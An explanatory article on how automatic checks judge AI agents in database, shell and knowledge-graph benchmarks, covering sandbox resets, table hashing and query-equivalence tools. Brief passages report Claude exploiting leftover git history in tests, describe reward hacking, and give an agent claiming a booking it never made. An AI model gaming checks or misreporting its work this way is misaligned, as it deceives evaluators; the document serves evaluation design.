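# Automatic checks of agent actions in databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs

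## What an automatic check of an agent consists of

An automatic check is a program that decides, after an AI agent stops, whether the agent completed its task. Researchers use checks to compare agents, and developers use them to notice when a new version is worse than the old one. A program can judge far more runs than people have time to read, so some developers now train agents on the results of checks. A check requires the agent to leave something a program can read, such as a changed table, a new file or a list of names.

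### Agents, sandboxes and the systems inside them

An agent here is a language model that uses tools over many steps. It receives a task in ordinary language, then issues commands one at a time, reading each result before choosing the next, until it declares the task finished or reaches a turn limit. The full sequence of its actions and observations is called its trajectory.

The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system that researchers can reset and where the agent can act without affecting anything outside. The sandbox is usually a Docker container, a small self-contained system that the Docker software starts from a stored template called an image. Every container from the same image starts with the same files and programs.

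A SQL database keeps data in tables with named columns. SQL is the language for working with these tables. A SELECT statement reads rows, while INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE statements add, change and remove them.

A shell is a program that takes typed commands, such as listing a directory or adding a user account, and has the operating system carry them out. Bash is the most common shell on Linux. Each command returns a number called the exit code, which by convention is 0 if the command succeeded.

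A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, called entities. For example, a relation named "parent institution" might link the National Wine Centre of Australia to the institution above it. SPARQL is the query language for many knowledge graphs, as SQL is for tables.

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from data. Changing even one character of the data almost certainly changes the hash, so a program can compare two large tables by comparing their hashes. A mismatch shows that the tables differ, but not where.

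### Where the three environments came from

Earlier work graded models on turning a single question into a single SQL query, and tested multi-step agents mostly in text games. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) combines a database, an operating system and a knowledge graph in one test of agents, alongside five other environments with games and web pages. The test set has 300 database tasks, 144 operating-system tasks and 150 knowledge-graph tasks. The knowledge graph is Freebase, which has more than 45 million entities and 3 billion facts. This is far too much to describe to a model in advance, so the agent has to explore it with a few simple query tools.

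*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, May 2025) kept only these three environments. To test whether an agent improves with experience, it ran the tasks one after another in a fixed order, with 500 for the database, 500 for the operating system and 396 for the knowledge graph. Its introduction gives "SQL query validation, OS state hashing, SPARQL output verification" as examples of the benchmark's automatic verification. This is the origin of the three-part list, which is a little less precise than it looks, as explained below.

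Researchers still use these environments, although newer models have replaced the ones first tested in them. *AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) runs the database, operating-system and knowledge-graph tasks in containers to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and learns from a score. *Learning What to Remember* (Lai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses LifelongAgentBench's three environments to study which past experiences an agent should keep. Each task in these three environments ends in a reward of 0 or 1.

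### The four parts of a check

Every check needs a fixed starting state, the agent's run, an observation of the outcome, and a comparison with something that the task's author recorded in advance. Liu and colleagues show each model a small demonstration task that has all four. The task is to count the files in /etc, the directory where Linux keeps its settings. The starting state is a container. During its run, the agent first lists the directory, but the list is too long and gets cut off, so the agent has the shell count the entries instead. It then submits the count, 220. The testing software reads this answer, which is the observation, and runs a checking script to make the comparison.

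The number 220 is right only for that container. Another Linux machine, or the same one after someone has installed a program, could easily have 231. A reference answer, meaning the result, query or state that the task's author recorded as correct, applies to a particular starting state and can become wrong if that state changes.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) covers software that writes checks automatically, which requires an exact definition of what a check receives. In its notation, *T* is the task statement, *E₀* the starting state, *τ* the trajectory, and *E_f* the final state, which is everything in the sandbox after the actions in *τ* have run on *E₀*. A check *V* receives some of these as evidence and returns PASS, FAIL or no verdict.

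The amount of evidence a check receives varies considerably between benchmarks. In τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the check receives the messages and the database as it was before and after the conversation. In Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a command line, the check receives only the files as the agent left them, so it can't detect actions that left no trace in those files.

When the trajectory and the state are both relevant to a requirement, *Veritas* (Zhang and colleagues) bases the check on the state. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, and only the database shows whether it did. *Veritas* uses the trajectory for things the state cannot show, such as whether the agent asked a customer to confirm before it issued a refund.

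A run can also end without a verdict because the check crashed or evidence went missing. Such a run should not count as a pass. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, treats a run as unresolved if evidence collection failed, unless there is independent proof that the agent did harm.

### Resetting the sandbox

Two of the sample operating-system tasks in LifelongAgentBench include creating a user group named "devteam". If both ran in the same container, one after the other, the group would already exist when the second agent started. The agent's command to create the group might then return an error, and the check could wrongly fail the agent. The check could also wrongly pass the agent, because a condition that tests only whether the group exists would hold even if the agent had done nothing to create it.

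Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the git history (the log of changes to the code) left by earlier attempts. The guide also warns that leftover files, cached data or exhausted memory can make several runs fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent.

Zheng and colleagues reset their two changeable environments in different ways. For the operating system, they destroy the container after every task and start a new one from the original image, because shell commands can have such varied and wide effects that rolling all of them back is difficult. For the database, they use one MySQL container for the whole evaluation, because starting a container is slow and doing so hundreds of times would lengthen the evaluation considerably. The framework creates the tables that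 each task needs before the task starts and deletes them afterwards.

Deleting the tables is a reasonable shortcut for databases, but it is a weaker reset because it undoes only what the agent did inside them. If the agent's account had the rights to change a server setting or add a database user, such a change would survive into the next task. Zheng and colleagues make a similar point against WebArena, which tests agents on websites. Its containers take about a minute each to start, and its developers recommend starting them once and ordering the tasks so that they do not interfere with one another. Zheng and colleagues reply that nobody can tell from the goals alone which tasks will interfere, because agents act unpredictably. The same problem could occur in a shared database, but it is much less likely.

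The problem hardly arises with the knowledge graph, because none of the agent's seven tools there writes to it. The tools look up relations, follow them, intersect sets, count and so on.

Removing a container to reset the environment also deletes the evidence inside it, so the evidence has to be saved first. V³AST-Bench, which uses a fresh container for each task, saves the verdict and the supporting evidence before removing the container.

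### What a check can inspect

When a task asks a question, the check inspects the agent's answer. For example, one of LifelongAgentBench's database tasks asks for the model, year and price of every vehicle currently available, with the most expensive first. A correct run doesn't change the database, so the check only compares the submitted rows with the reference answer. Knowledge-graph tasks work in much the same way, but the answer is a set of entities or a count instead of rows.

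Other tasks ask for a change, so a check can inspect the whole final state. Another LifelongAgentBench task asks the agent to insert a payment of 75 by credit card for member 102, dated 15 October 2023. The framework then computes a hash of the database and compares it with the hash that a correct insertion produces. The agent's final message does not affect the result, and AgentBench even tells models that the answer field can contain anything after a modification. The comparison also detects damage, since the hashes would differ if the agent inserted the payment correctly but also deleted somebody else's. However, harmless differences in the compared data also cause the check to fail.

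"Whole" here means only a whole table or database, not the rest of the computer. An operating system keeps writing logs and timestamps while it runs, so two correct runs would rarely leave identical disks. For such systems, a check script usually tests a set of chosen conditions on the final state, one by one.

A check on chosen conditions can miss changes that its author didn't think to test for. In one LifelongAgentBench task, the directory /tmp/cleanup contains a temporary file and two subdirectories, the first holding another temporary file and the second a log file. The agent must remove both temporary files, delete any empty directories inside /tmp/cleanup, and make sure that /tmp/cleanup itself still exists. A script could test that the temporary files and the first subdirectory are gone and that /tmp/cleanup is present. An agent that also deleted the log file and its directory would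 pass, although the task didn't ask for that deletion. Comparing the whole directory with its expected final state would expose the error.

The last condition in the example has another peculiarity: /tmp/cleanup exists before the agent does anything. On its own, that condition would pass an agent that sat idle. It is still useful, because it catches an agent that deletes too much, but some other condition has to be false at the start. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which generates practice tasks for tool-using agents, tests for this directly. It represents a task's requirements as conditions *v₁* to *v_J*, each worth 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not, and multiplies them:

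*verdict = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_J*

If any condition is unmet, the product is 0. For tasks that should change something, the software first tests the target conditions on the starting state and revises or regenerates any that are already true. Similarly, if a newly written check in *Veritas* accepts a result known to be wrong, such as the unchanged starting state, the software has the check rewritten once.

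A check can also include a list of states that resemble success but must fail. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate on-screen controls, has such a list for each task. It counts only what the agent has committed, so if a form needs a click on "Save", choosing the right option without saving it does not pass.

According to its appendix, LifelongAgentBench hashes the database but decides operating-system tasks by whether an evaluation script returns 0, so the term "OS state hashing" in the paper's three-part list needs a small correction. The paper does mention file checksums, in its account of how Zheng and colleagues validated the command sequences while building the tasks. The evaluation script tests chosen conditions, so it can miss stray changes that a hash of the operating system's state would reveal.

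### False passes and false fails

A check can wrongly pass a run or wrongly fail one. A false pass occurs when the check accepts a run in which the agent did not do the task. Suppose an AI agent has to book a flight, and the check searches its last message for the words "Your flight has been booked". If the agent writes them without making the booking, the check passes even though the database contains no reservation. Anthropic uses this example to distinguish what an agent reports from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists.

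A false fail occurs when the check rejects a run that did the task. Anthropic found one in CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The check marked an agent's answer of 96.12 wrong because the reference answer was 96.124991…, although two decimals would have been enough for most people who asked for that number.

A false pass or a false fail distorts an agent's score, and does more damage when the agent learns from the results. Lai and colleagues' agents store only experiences that the environment has confirmed as successful, so a false pass would add a failed attempt to memory as an example to follow, and a false fail would keep out a method that works. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns a pass, so an agent can learn to exploit a flaw in the check instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

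Fixing one error can easily cause the other. If the check for the CORE-Bench task accepted any answer within 0.01 of the reference, 96.12 would pass. If it accepted any answer within 5, 92 would pass too, and an agent that had botched the calculation could get credit. Someone has to decide how much difference to tolerate for each task before the agent starts.

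## Comparing the results of SQL queries

When a task asks a question about a database, the check compares two collections of rows: the agent's result and the reference answer. Suppose a shop's database contains this table, named "orders":

| order_id | customer_id |
| --- | --- |
| 101 | 2 |
| 102 | 2 |
| 103 | 3 |

The query `SELECT customer_id FROM orders` returns one row for every order: 2, 2, 3. The query `SELECT DISTINCT customer_id FROM orders` drops repeated rows and returns 2, 3. Some benchmarks would count these two results as equal and others would not.

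### Sets, multisets and lists

Let *A(r)* be the number of times a row *r* occurs in result *A*, and *B(r)* the number of times it occurs in result *B*. Benchmarks use three definitions of equality:

- *A* and *B* are equal as sets if they contain the same rows, regardless of repeats. For every row *r*, *A(r)* > 0 exactly when *B(r)* > 0.
- *A* and *B* are equal as multisets if every row occurs equally often in both, so that *A(r)* = *B(r)* for every row *r*.
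- *A* and *B* are equal as lists if they have the same length and the same row in every position.

| Results | As sets | As multisets | As lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 2, 3 and 2, 3 | equal | different | different |
| 2, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 2 | equal | equal | different |

Results that are equal as lists are also equal as multisets, and results that are equal as multisets are also equal as sets. Comparing results as sets is therefore the most lenient of the three checks.

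Whether two query results should count as equal depends on the question. If someone asks which customers have ordered anything, repeated customers don't matter, and the results can be compared as sets. If they ask for the customer behind each order, the repeats matter. If they want the customers sorted by number, the order matters too. A SQL database doesn't guarantee any particular row order unless the query contains an ORDER BY clause, so a check that always compared results as ordered lists would fail many correct answers.

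BIRD, a popular benchmark for turning questions into SQL, compares sets. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SPOTIT*, write its rule for a generated query *P*, a reference query *Q* and a test database *D* as follows:

*P passes if, for every row r: r is in P(D) ⇔ r is in Q(D)*

Here *P(D)* is the result of running *P* on *D*. The rule compares results as sets, so it ignores duplicates and order. A query that returns 2, 2, 3 passes when the expected result is 2, 3, and so does a query that returns a ranking in reverse order.

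Liu and colleagues explain that AgentBench's database check also ignores order but otherwise requires an exact match. If the answer is a single number, the check accepts equivalent ways of writing it, such as 5, "5.0" and "+5". Their rule does not cover repeated values. The check would accept a list of vehicles in any order, even if the task was to list the most expensive first.

Some checks consider row order only when the reference query contains ORDER BY. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao et al., 2026), a study of how checks affect the measured reliability of SQL systems, uses this convention. It usually works, but a query may need ORDER BY for another reason. For example, a reference query for "Which three products are cheapest?" has to sort the products by price to select the first three. The question doesn't ask for them in a particular order, but an agent that listed them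 in a different order from the reference would fail the check.

People can instead decide from the question whether row order matters. *DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in a benchmark of 410 tasks for data agents, which answer questions by searching databases, documents and other files. The benchmark was also the official test of a 2026 competition for these agents. Two expert reviewers judge each question separately, and the task enters the benchmark only if they agree. Order matters in 92 of the tasks, and the check compares results for the others as multisets.

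### Columns, numbers, missing values and ties

Two results can contain the same information with their columns in a different order. If a question asks for each fund's name and return, for example, a table that lists the return first is usually acceptable. DataSpace's check therefore looks for any ordering of the agent's columns that makes the two tables match. It has to move whole columns, because rearranging each row separately could match values that belong in different columns.

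The check does not score column headings, since "Return" and "Annual return" can mean the same thing. As a result, a table with the wrong headings can pass. For example, one DataSpace task asks for each fund's return and the benchmark return for its category, both as percentages. An agent that swapped the two headings would pass, although its table would show every fund doing worse than its benchmark when in fact every fund did better.

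Values need a canonical form, meaning one agreed way of writing them. For each column, DataSpace's reviewers record whether it holds text, numbers, dates, times or true/false values, and how precise any numbers must be. The check then converts both tables to that form, trimming spaces around text and giving accented letters a single encoding, because a computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. AgentBench's exception for numbers is much narrower. Read literally, it covers only single-number answers, so an answer of 5.0 and 7 could fail against 5 and 7.

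Rounding puts numbers in a canonical form, but it can separate values that are almost identical. To two decimals, 2.4449 becomes 2.44 and 2.4451 becomes 2.45, while 2.4451 and 2.4549 both become 2.45 although they are much further apart. A check can avoid this by accepting any difference up to a fixed tolerance, but then matching rows becomes harder. With a tolerance of 0.01, 1.00 matches 1.01 and 1.01 matches 1.02, but 1.00 doesn't match 1.02. The program therefore has to find a way to pair every row in one result with a row in the other, instead of just counting identical rows.

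SQL marks a missing value as NULL. Comparing NULL with anything, even another NULL, gives "unknown" instead of "true". A check that compared rows with SQL's equals sign would therefore reject two identical rows if they contained a NULL. DataSpace avoids this by converting every missing value to the same marker before the comparison.

A related problem arises when a query finds nothing. When no products match, a query that sums their prices returns one row containing NULL, whereas a query that lists them returns no rows. Most people would take both results to mean that there were no such products. Klopfenstein and colleagues did not penalize queries for this difference.

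A query that keeps only the first few rows can have more than one correct result when rows tie. For example, a query ending in `ORDER BY price DESC LIMIT 1` returns the most expensive vehicle, but if two vehicles share the highest price, the database may return either. A check that accepts only one of them would then fail an agent that correctly named the other. Task designers can prevent this by making sure the data contain no tie at the cut-off or by stating in the task how to break one.

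Even software that reasons about SQL can report a false difference between two queries when rows are tied. Klopfenstein and colleagues describe two queries for the name of the user who wrote the most-viewed post. Their software found a small database on which the queries seemed to give different names. All the view counts in it were NULL, so the posts were tied, and the software had broken the tie differently from SQLite, the database program that BIRD uses.

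### Why benchmarks run the queries

Early benchmarks compared the text of a generated query with the text of the reference query. This rejects many correct queries, because there are several ways to write the same request in SQL. For example, if ages are whole numbers, `age > 34` and `age >= 35` select the same people.

Spider, a benchmark from 2018, used a more forgiving method called exact set match, which split the predicted and reference queries into clauses and compared them regardless of order. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) tested this method on 21 systems submitted to Spider. Exact set match wrongly rejected 2.5% of a system's predictions on average and 8.1% in the worst case. One system was right on 61% of questions, but the method underestimated its accuracy by 8% and ranked five less accurate systems above it.

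The old metric could also be too lenient. It did not check constants, so a query about Bob could pass when the question was about Alice. A bug also made it ignore the conditions that link one table to another, but Zhong and colleagues fixed the bug before their comparison.

A generated query can be checked by running it and the reference query and comparing their results, so differences in wording don't matter. Spider's leaderboard switched to an official metric based on execution in 2020, and BIRD uses execution too. However, two queries with different meanings can return the same rows when they are compared on a single database.

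### When different queries agree by coincidence

If a table contains the ids 1, 3 and 4, a query for every id greater than 1 and a query for every id greater than 2 both return 3 and 4. A check that compares results on this table alone would count the queries as equivalent, but adding a row with id 2 would make their results differ.

Queries with different meanings often return the same result on a single database. Liu, Qiao and colleagues found 688 pairs of different questions in Spider whose reference queries returned identical results on the database supplied with the benchmark. When they ran the same queries on a larger collection of databases, only 3 pairs still matched on every database. They also deliberately introduced small errors into reference queries, such as dropping a condition or reversing a comparison. Of the 832 altered queries that gave a different result from the original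 on at least one database in the collection, 7.0% gave the same result as the original on the supplied database.

*The Stochastic Shift* (2026) gives an example similar to the shop's orders. A generated query left out a required DISTINCT but passed because the database contained no duplicates at the time. When asked to invent data that would expose errors, a language model caught this flawed query and all the others in the test, but it also rejected about 32% of the correct queries.

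A wrong query can return the correct result by coincidence. This doesn't matter to a user who only wants to know once how many orders came in last week, but a user who runs the query every Monday may get wrong numbers as the data changes. A benchmark is closer to the second case, since researchers use its scores to predict how a system will do on other questions and data.

Zhong and colleagues made coincidental matches much rarer by running each query on a set of several databases, which they call a distilled test suite. They build the suite in three steps. For example, a reference query might ask for the names of people aged 34 or over whose name contains "Alice".

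The method first generates "neighbours" of the reference query, each with one small change. One neighbour asks for people over 34, another for people named Bob, and another drops the age condition. Spider's reference queries have an average of 94 neighbours each.

The program then fills databases with random data. Random values would rarely include anyone aged exactly 34, so it adds constants from the query and near misses, such as 35 or a name with "Alice" in the middle. It also keeps the links between tables valid. If every person's state of birth must appear in a table of states, it fills in the states first.

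Finally, the program goes through the random databases and keeps one only if it distinguishes the reference query from a neighbour that no database kept so far could distinguish from it. For example, it needs a database with an Alice who is exactly 34 to tell "34 or over" from "over 34". A generated query passes if it returns the same result as the reference query on every database kept.

Spider's original databases failed to distinguish about 5% of the neighbours from the reference query, while using 1,000 random databases for each group of tables reduced this to less than 1%. Some of the remaining neighbours were equivalent to the reference query, so no database could have distinguished them. Building the suites took about a week on 16 processors, but developers can reuse the suites. Zhong and colleagues also examined 100 predictions on which their suites disagreed with Spider's metric,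 and the suites were right every time.

Later evidence is less favourable. Liu, Qiao and colleagues asked two SQL experts to judge the answers of two newer models without knowing how the suite had marked them. The experts judged 17.7% and 15.1% of the accepted answers to be wrong, compared with 36.8% and 36.3% of the rejected ones, so most of the rejected answers were not wrong in their view. These disagreements arise partly because some reference queries are themselves wrong, as a later section discusses, and partly because a random database can contain values that would never occur in a real one, which can make a query fail.

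*SynSQL* (2026) generates extra databases for BIRD and requires a query's results to match on these as well as on the original. Accuracy fell by 6–9%, but the ranking of the systems stayed largely the same.

### Searching for a database that separates two queries

A test suite contains only the databases that someone generated for it. Klopfenstein and colleagues instead search for a database on which a particular generated query and its reference query return different results. Their tool, SpotIt, does this search with an SMT solver, a program that takes a logical formula with unknowns and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none.

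The queries for ids greater than 1 and greater than 2 show how this works. SpotIt starts with a table that has at most one row and calls the unknown id in that row *x*. It then describes what each query would return:

- If *x* > 1, the first query returns *x*. Otherwise it returns nothing.
- If *x* > 2, the second query returns *x*. Otherwise it returns nothing.

It adds the requirement that the two results differ and passes everything to the solver. Numbers above 2 satisfy both conditions and numbers below 2 satisfy neither, so the only whole-number solution is *x* = 2. The solver has found the missing row, and a table containing just that row shows that the queries are not equivalent.

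Realistic queries need more rows, so SpotIt repeats the search with tables of up to two rows, then three, until it reaches a limit *K*, which was 5 in the main experiment. When the solver finds a counterexample, SpotIt runs both queries on it in SQLite to confirm that their results differ. This removes false alarms like the one about tied posts. Between 93% and 96% of the solver's counterexamples passed this check, depending on the system that wrote the queries.

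SpotIt extends *VeriEQL* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a tool for comparing complex queries. VeriEQL represents each possible row by unknown values and a marker for whether the row has been deleted. A condition in a query can then delete rows without the program knowing in advance how many will remain. To compare multisets, VeriEQL checks that both results have the same number of remaining rows and that each row occurs equally often in both.

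VeriEQL also includes the database's rules in the formula. If every user must have a different id, a counterexample with two identical ids doesn't count, because the real database could never contain it. Random test databases also satisfy some of these rules, but an SMT solver can handle more kinds, such as a requirement that a price be positive.

In one programming exercise about a social network, the task is to recommend pages that user 1's friends like but user 1 does not. One query uses an INNER JOIN, which combines rows from two tables only where they match. The other uses a LEFT JOIN, which keeps every row of the first table and fills in NULL where the second has no match. If user 1 has no friends, the INNER JOIN query correctly returns nothing, but the LEFT JOIN query can recommend a page called NULL. A test database in which everyone has friends might never reveal the mistake.

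He and colleagues tested VeriEQL on 24,455 pairs of queries. It settled 77% of them within its size limit, whereas the best earlier tool of this kind settled less than 2%. In SpotIt, Klopfenstein and colleagues added better support for text and dates, which are common in questions people ask about data. For instance, SpotIt represents a date as a year, a month and a day, with rules for month lengths and leap years. They also changed the definition of equality from multisets to sets to match BIRD's own rule.

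The SpotIt evaluation covered the output of ten leading systems on 1,533 BIRD questions. SpotIt examined only queries that had already passed BIRD's check, so it could lower a score but not raise it. It usually found a counterexample within seconds. Running every system's queries on the counterexamples found for the other systems exposed a few more differences.

Klopfenstein and colleagues put the fall in accuracy at 11.3% to 14.2%. Their detailed results work out slightly differently, at 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points without the shared counterexamples and 10.2 to 14.3 with them. The six systems that BIRD's check had ranked highest changed places:

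| System | BIRD's check | SpotIt with shared counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSC-SQL (32B) | 71.32% (1st) | 57.82% (4th) |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% (2nd) | 59.13% (1st) |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% (3rd) | 55.02% (6th) |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23% (4th) | 59.00% (2nd) |
| CSC-SQL (7B) | 69.17% (5th) | 57.95% (3rd) |
| RSL-SQL | 67.67% (6th) | 55.80% (5th) |

The other four kept their positions. Less than four points had separated the top six under BIRD's check, so a modest difference in how often each system passed by coincidence could reorder them.

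A lower score under SpotIt doesn't necessarily mean that a system answered more questions wrongly, because SpotIt compares the generated query with the reference query, not with the question. Two of its examples, both from a medical database, illustrate this problem.

In the first example, the question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The database records a normal result as "-" and a borderline one as "+-". Neither should count as abnormal, and the generated query excludes both. The reference query uses the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, which excludes only "-" because SQLite treats the text '+-' on its own as false. On BIRD's database both queries return 28 August 1989. SpotIt's counterexample has a single patient with a borderline result. The reference query wrongly returns this patient's birth date, while the generated query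 returns nothing. All ten systems had written queries that differed from the reference query.

The second question is how many male patients tested between 1995 and 1997 had Behçet's disease and did not stay in hospital. The reference query uses `COUNT(T1.id)`, which counts matching examinations, while the generated query uses `COUNT(DISTINCT patient.id)`, which counts each patient once. Both return 2 on BIRD's database, but the reference query would count a patient twice if he had two matching examinations. Klopfenstein and colleagues regard the question as ambiguous, since someone interested in the hospital's workload might want to count examinations. But the wording is "how many male patients", and most people would probably expect each man to count once.

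BIRD compares results as sets, which ignores repeated rows. This leniency does not help here, because each of these queries returns a single row containing a number. If duplicates change that number, the results differ even as sets.

### What a bounded search can guarantee

No program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they return the same results on all possible databases. A table can record the run of a computer program, with the contents of its memory at every step, and a SQL query can return a row if the table contains a valid record that ends with the program stopping. This query is equivalent to one that never returns anything exactly when the program never stops. A program that could decide equivalence for every pair of queries could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which is known to be impossible.

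A method that could decide whether any two SQL queries are equivalent could also decide whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for every program, and in 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot extended the result to finite structures, which include databases.

The limit affects only the answer that two queries are equivalent. If they differ, a program that tries larger and larger databases will eventually find one on which their results differ, but if they are equivalent, the search will go on forever, and there is generally no point at which the program can safely stop. A size limit such as SpotIt's *K* solves this by ending the search early.

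If the solver proves that there is no counterexample up to *K*, the queries return the same result on every permitted database with at most *K* rows in each table, but they may still differ on larger ones. Suppose one query lists customers with more than five orders and another lists customers with more than six. With at most five rows in the orders table, both return nothing, so a search with *K* = 5 would miss the difference, which appears only when a customer has exactly six orders.

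Such cases seem fairly rare in BIRD. Klopfenstein and colleagues varied *K* from 1 to 7 for one system and found many more counterexamples with two rows than with one, but few more beyond three. Still, their corrected scores are upper limits on how often the generated queries match the reference queries. A query also keeps its pass if the solver runs out of time or the query uses a feature that SpotIt doesn't support. SpotIt could handle about 94% to 97% of the pairs it examined on BIRD, but on the harder Spider 2.0 it could handle only 60.9% for one system and 50.9% for GPT-5. It still found counterexamples for 8 of the 57 GPT-5 queries that had passed on Spider 2.0.

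The formulas also grow quickly. In *Bound to be Complete*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that one pair of Spider queries produced a formula with 2,916 parts when each table had at most one row, and 18,001 parts when it had at most three. They built a faster tool, SQLUTION, which uses U-expressions instead of writing out each result row by row. A U-expression describes a query by how many copies of any given row the query returns, which is the function *A(r)* from the definition of multiset equality.

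U-expressions translate parts of SQL into simple arithmetic. A condition multiplies the number of copies by 1 if the row satisfies it and by 0 if it does not. UNION ALL, which puts two results together without removing repeats, adds the numbers. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, the first query combines all hotels with fewer than four stars and all hotels that cost less than 500, using UNION ALL. The second query returns only the hotels with fewer than four stars. If *h(r)* is the number of times hotel *r* occurs in the table, and square brackets stand for 1 or 0, the two queries are:

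*A(r) = h(r) × [stars < 4] + h(r) × [price < 500]*

*B(r) = h(r) × [stars < 4]*

The difference is *h(r)* × [price < 500], so any hotel that costs less than 500 makes the queries' results differ. A three-star hotel at 400 would occur twice in the first result and once in the second, so the results would differ as multisets but not as sets. A five-star hotel at 400 would occur only in the first result, so the results would differ even under BIRD's rule.

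This arithmetic needs two additions to cover most queries. Counting copies of rows doesn't capture their order, so SQLUTION rewrites LIMIT clauses in other terms and handles ORDER BY with separate formulas. These formulas test whether any two rows appear in opposite orders in the two results. Selecting only some of a table's columns can also require a sum over every possible row. SQLUTION makes this sum finite by limiting how many distinct rows each table may contain.

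Ding and colleagues tested SQLUTION on 997 pairs of queries derived from Spider, 271 of which were not equivalent. It supported every pair, while the best earlier tool supported 716, including 162 of the non-equivalent ones. Where both tools found a counterexample, SQLUTION took less than half the time in 92.9% of cases. Its search still has a size limit, so it gives the same kind of guarantee as before.

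### Checking an answer without its query

Test suites and solvers check what a query would return on other data, so they require the query itself, but many agents submit only an answer. In AgentBench, an agent can run several queries, read the results and then type its final answer as a list. A benchmark could save the queries, but if the agent combined several of them or did part of the calculation elsewhere, the benchmark can check only the final answer for that one database.

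A wrong method is more likely to match the reference answer by chance when the answer is small. Two different ways of counting patients can easily both give 2, but a wrong method is unlikely to reproduce a table with thousands of rows. DataSpace's reference answers range from a single value to 12,962 rows, so a pass is much stronger evidence of a correct method on some of its tasks than on others.

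The form of the answer also matters in DataSpace, which requires a CSV file and fails the agent if the file has missing or extra rows or columns. The best model in its tests, Grok 4.5, solved 66.34% of the tasks. Li and colleagues examined 136 of the model's failures and found that in 60 of them the agent had obtained the information it needed but added or left out columns when it wrote the answer. A missing column leaves part of the question unanswered, but an extra one is often harmless to the reader, so some of these failures may reflect difficulty following the required format more than difficulty analysing data.

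*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar et al., 2026) uses a much more lenient rule for its Data Agent Benchmark, which has 54 questions that each require data from more than one database. Agents answer in prose, and the check searches this text for the reference answer. If the question asks for a list of books, every correct title has to appear somewhere in the text. The check accepts any phrasing and any order, but the paper acknowledges that an agent also passes if it adds wrong values to the correct ones. An agent that listed every book in the database would therefore pass.

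The check's designers accepted that extra values in free-text answers would go undetected, because detecting them would have required a person or another language model to read each answer, and they wanted a check that always gives the same result for the same answer. A CSV file avoids this problem because everything in it is part of the answer, but the agent then has to get the table's layout right too.

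## Comparing database contents after a change

When an agent changes a table, the database returns little that a check could use. MySQL returns a message such as "1 row affected" after a successful INSERT, whether the agent recorded a payment of 75 correctly or mistyped it as 57. For INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE tasks, a check therefore inspects the table's contents afterwards.

As with queries, comparing the SQL would reject many correct runs. In one LifelongAgentBench task, the agent must mark experiment 105 as "completed" and set its hours to 48. The reference answer does both in a single UPDATE. An agent that used two statements, or that entered 84 by mistake and then corrected it, would leave the table in the same state. Under final-state evaluation, as Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) call it in *A Matter of TASTE*, a run passes if it ends in a state equivalent to the one the reference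 actions produce, whatever steps the agent took.

Let *E_f* be the final state and *E_R* the state that results from running the reference statement on a fresh copy of the starting state. If *c* puts a state into canonical form and *h* is a hash function, the check is:

*PASS if h(c(E_f)) = h(c(E_R)), otherwise FAIL*

A benchmark can calculate the hash of the correctly modified table in advance and store only that short string. Liu and colleagues do this for INSERT and UPDATE tasks in AgentBench. Zheng and colleagues use MD5, a common hash function, in LifelongAgentBench and also include DELETE tasks.

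### Computing a table hash

A typical way to hash a table has five steps:

1. Write each row as text in canonical form.
2. Hash the text of each row.
3. Sort the row hashes.
4. Join the sorted hashes into one text and hash that.
5. Compare the result with the hash of the table that the reference statement leaves.

In a simplified version of LifelongAgentBench's payment task, the agent must record a payment of 75 by member 102. The table already contains two payments, so a correct run leaves three. In the canonical form, payment_id has two digits, the other columns have three each, and the digits are joined together. Real hash functions are too long to work through by hand, so this example uses the remainder after division by 97, which is also used for the check digits in international bank account numbers.

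| payment_id | member_id | amount | Canonical form | Row hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 101 | 60 | 01101060 | 13 |
| 2 | 103 | 40 | 02103040 | 80 |
| 3 | 102 | 75 | 03102075 | 15 |

The sorted row hashes are 13, 15 and 80. Joined, they make 131580, which leaves a remainder of 48, and this is the table's hash. If the agent had entered 57 instead of 75, the third row's hash would be 94 and the joined text would be 138094. The table's hash would then be 63, and the check would fail the run.

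The procedure sorts the rows because a database can return them in different orders. Without sorting, the table above would give 81 in the order shown, while a copy with the new payment first would give 60. Sorting also keeps repeated rows, so the procedure compares tables as multisets.

Adding up the row hashes also makes their order irrelevant. A query in Sisense's *Hashing Tables to Ensure Consistency in Postgres, Redshift and MySQL* splits each row's MD5 hash into four numbers and sums each one over the whole table. A repeated row adds its numbers twice, so it changes the totals. Snowflake, a commercial database, has a built-in function that hashes all rows and columns of a table, and duplicate rows change its result too.

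### When different rows produce the same text

A canonical form must give the same text for rows that count as equal and different text for rows that don't. If two unequal rows produce the same text, any hash function will give them the same hash.

Joining a row's values with commas before comparing them can make different rows look identical. The values "a,b" and "c" become a,b,c, and so do "a" and "b,c". An agent that split a name or an address between two columns in the wrong place could therefore pass the check.

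Missing values cause a similar problem. MySQL's CONCAT_WS function, which can be used to write out rows as text, joins values with a separator but skips any that are NULL, according to *String Functions and Operators*, a chapter of the MySQL manual. Suppose customer 7 has one phone number, and the task is to move it from the "home phone" column to the "work phone" column. The row produces the same text before and after the move, so an agent that did nothing would pass.

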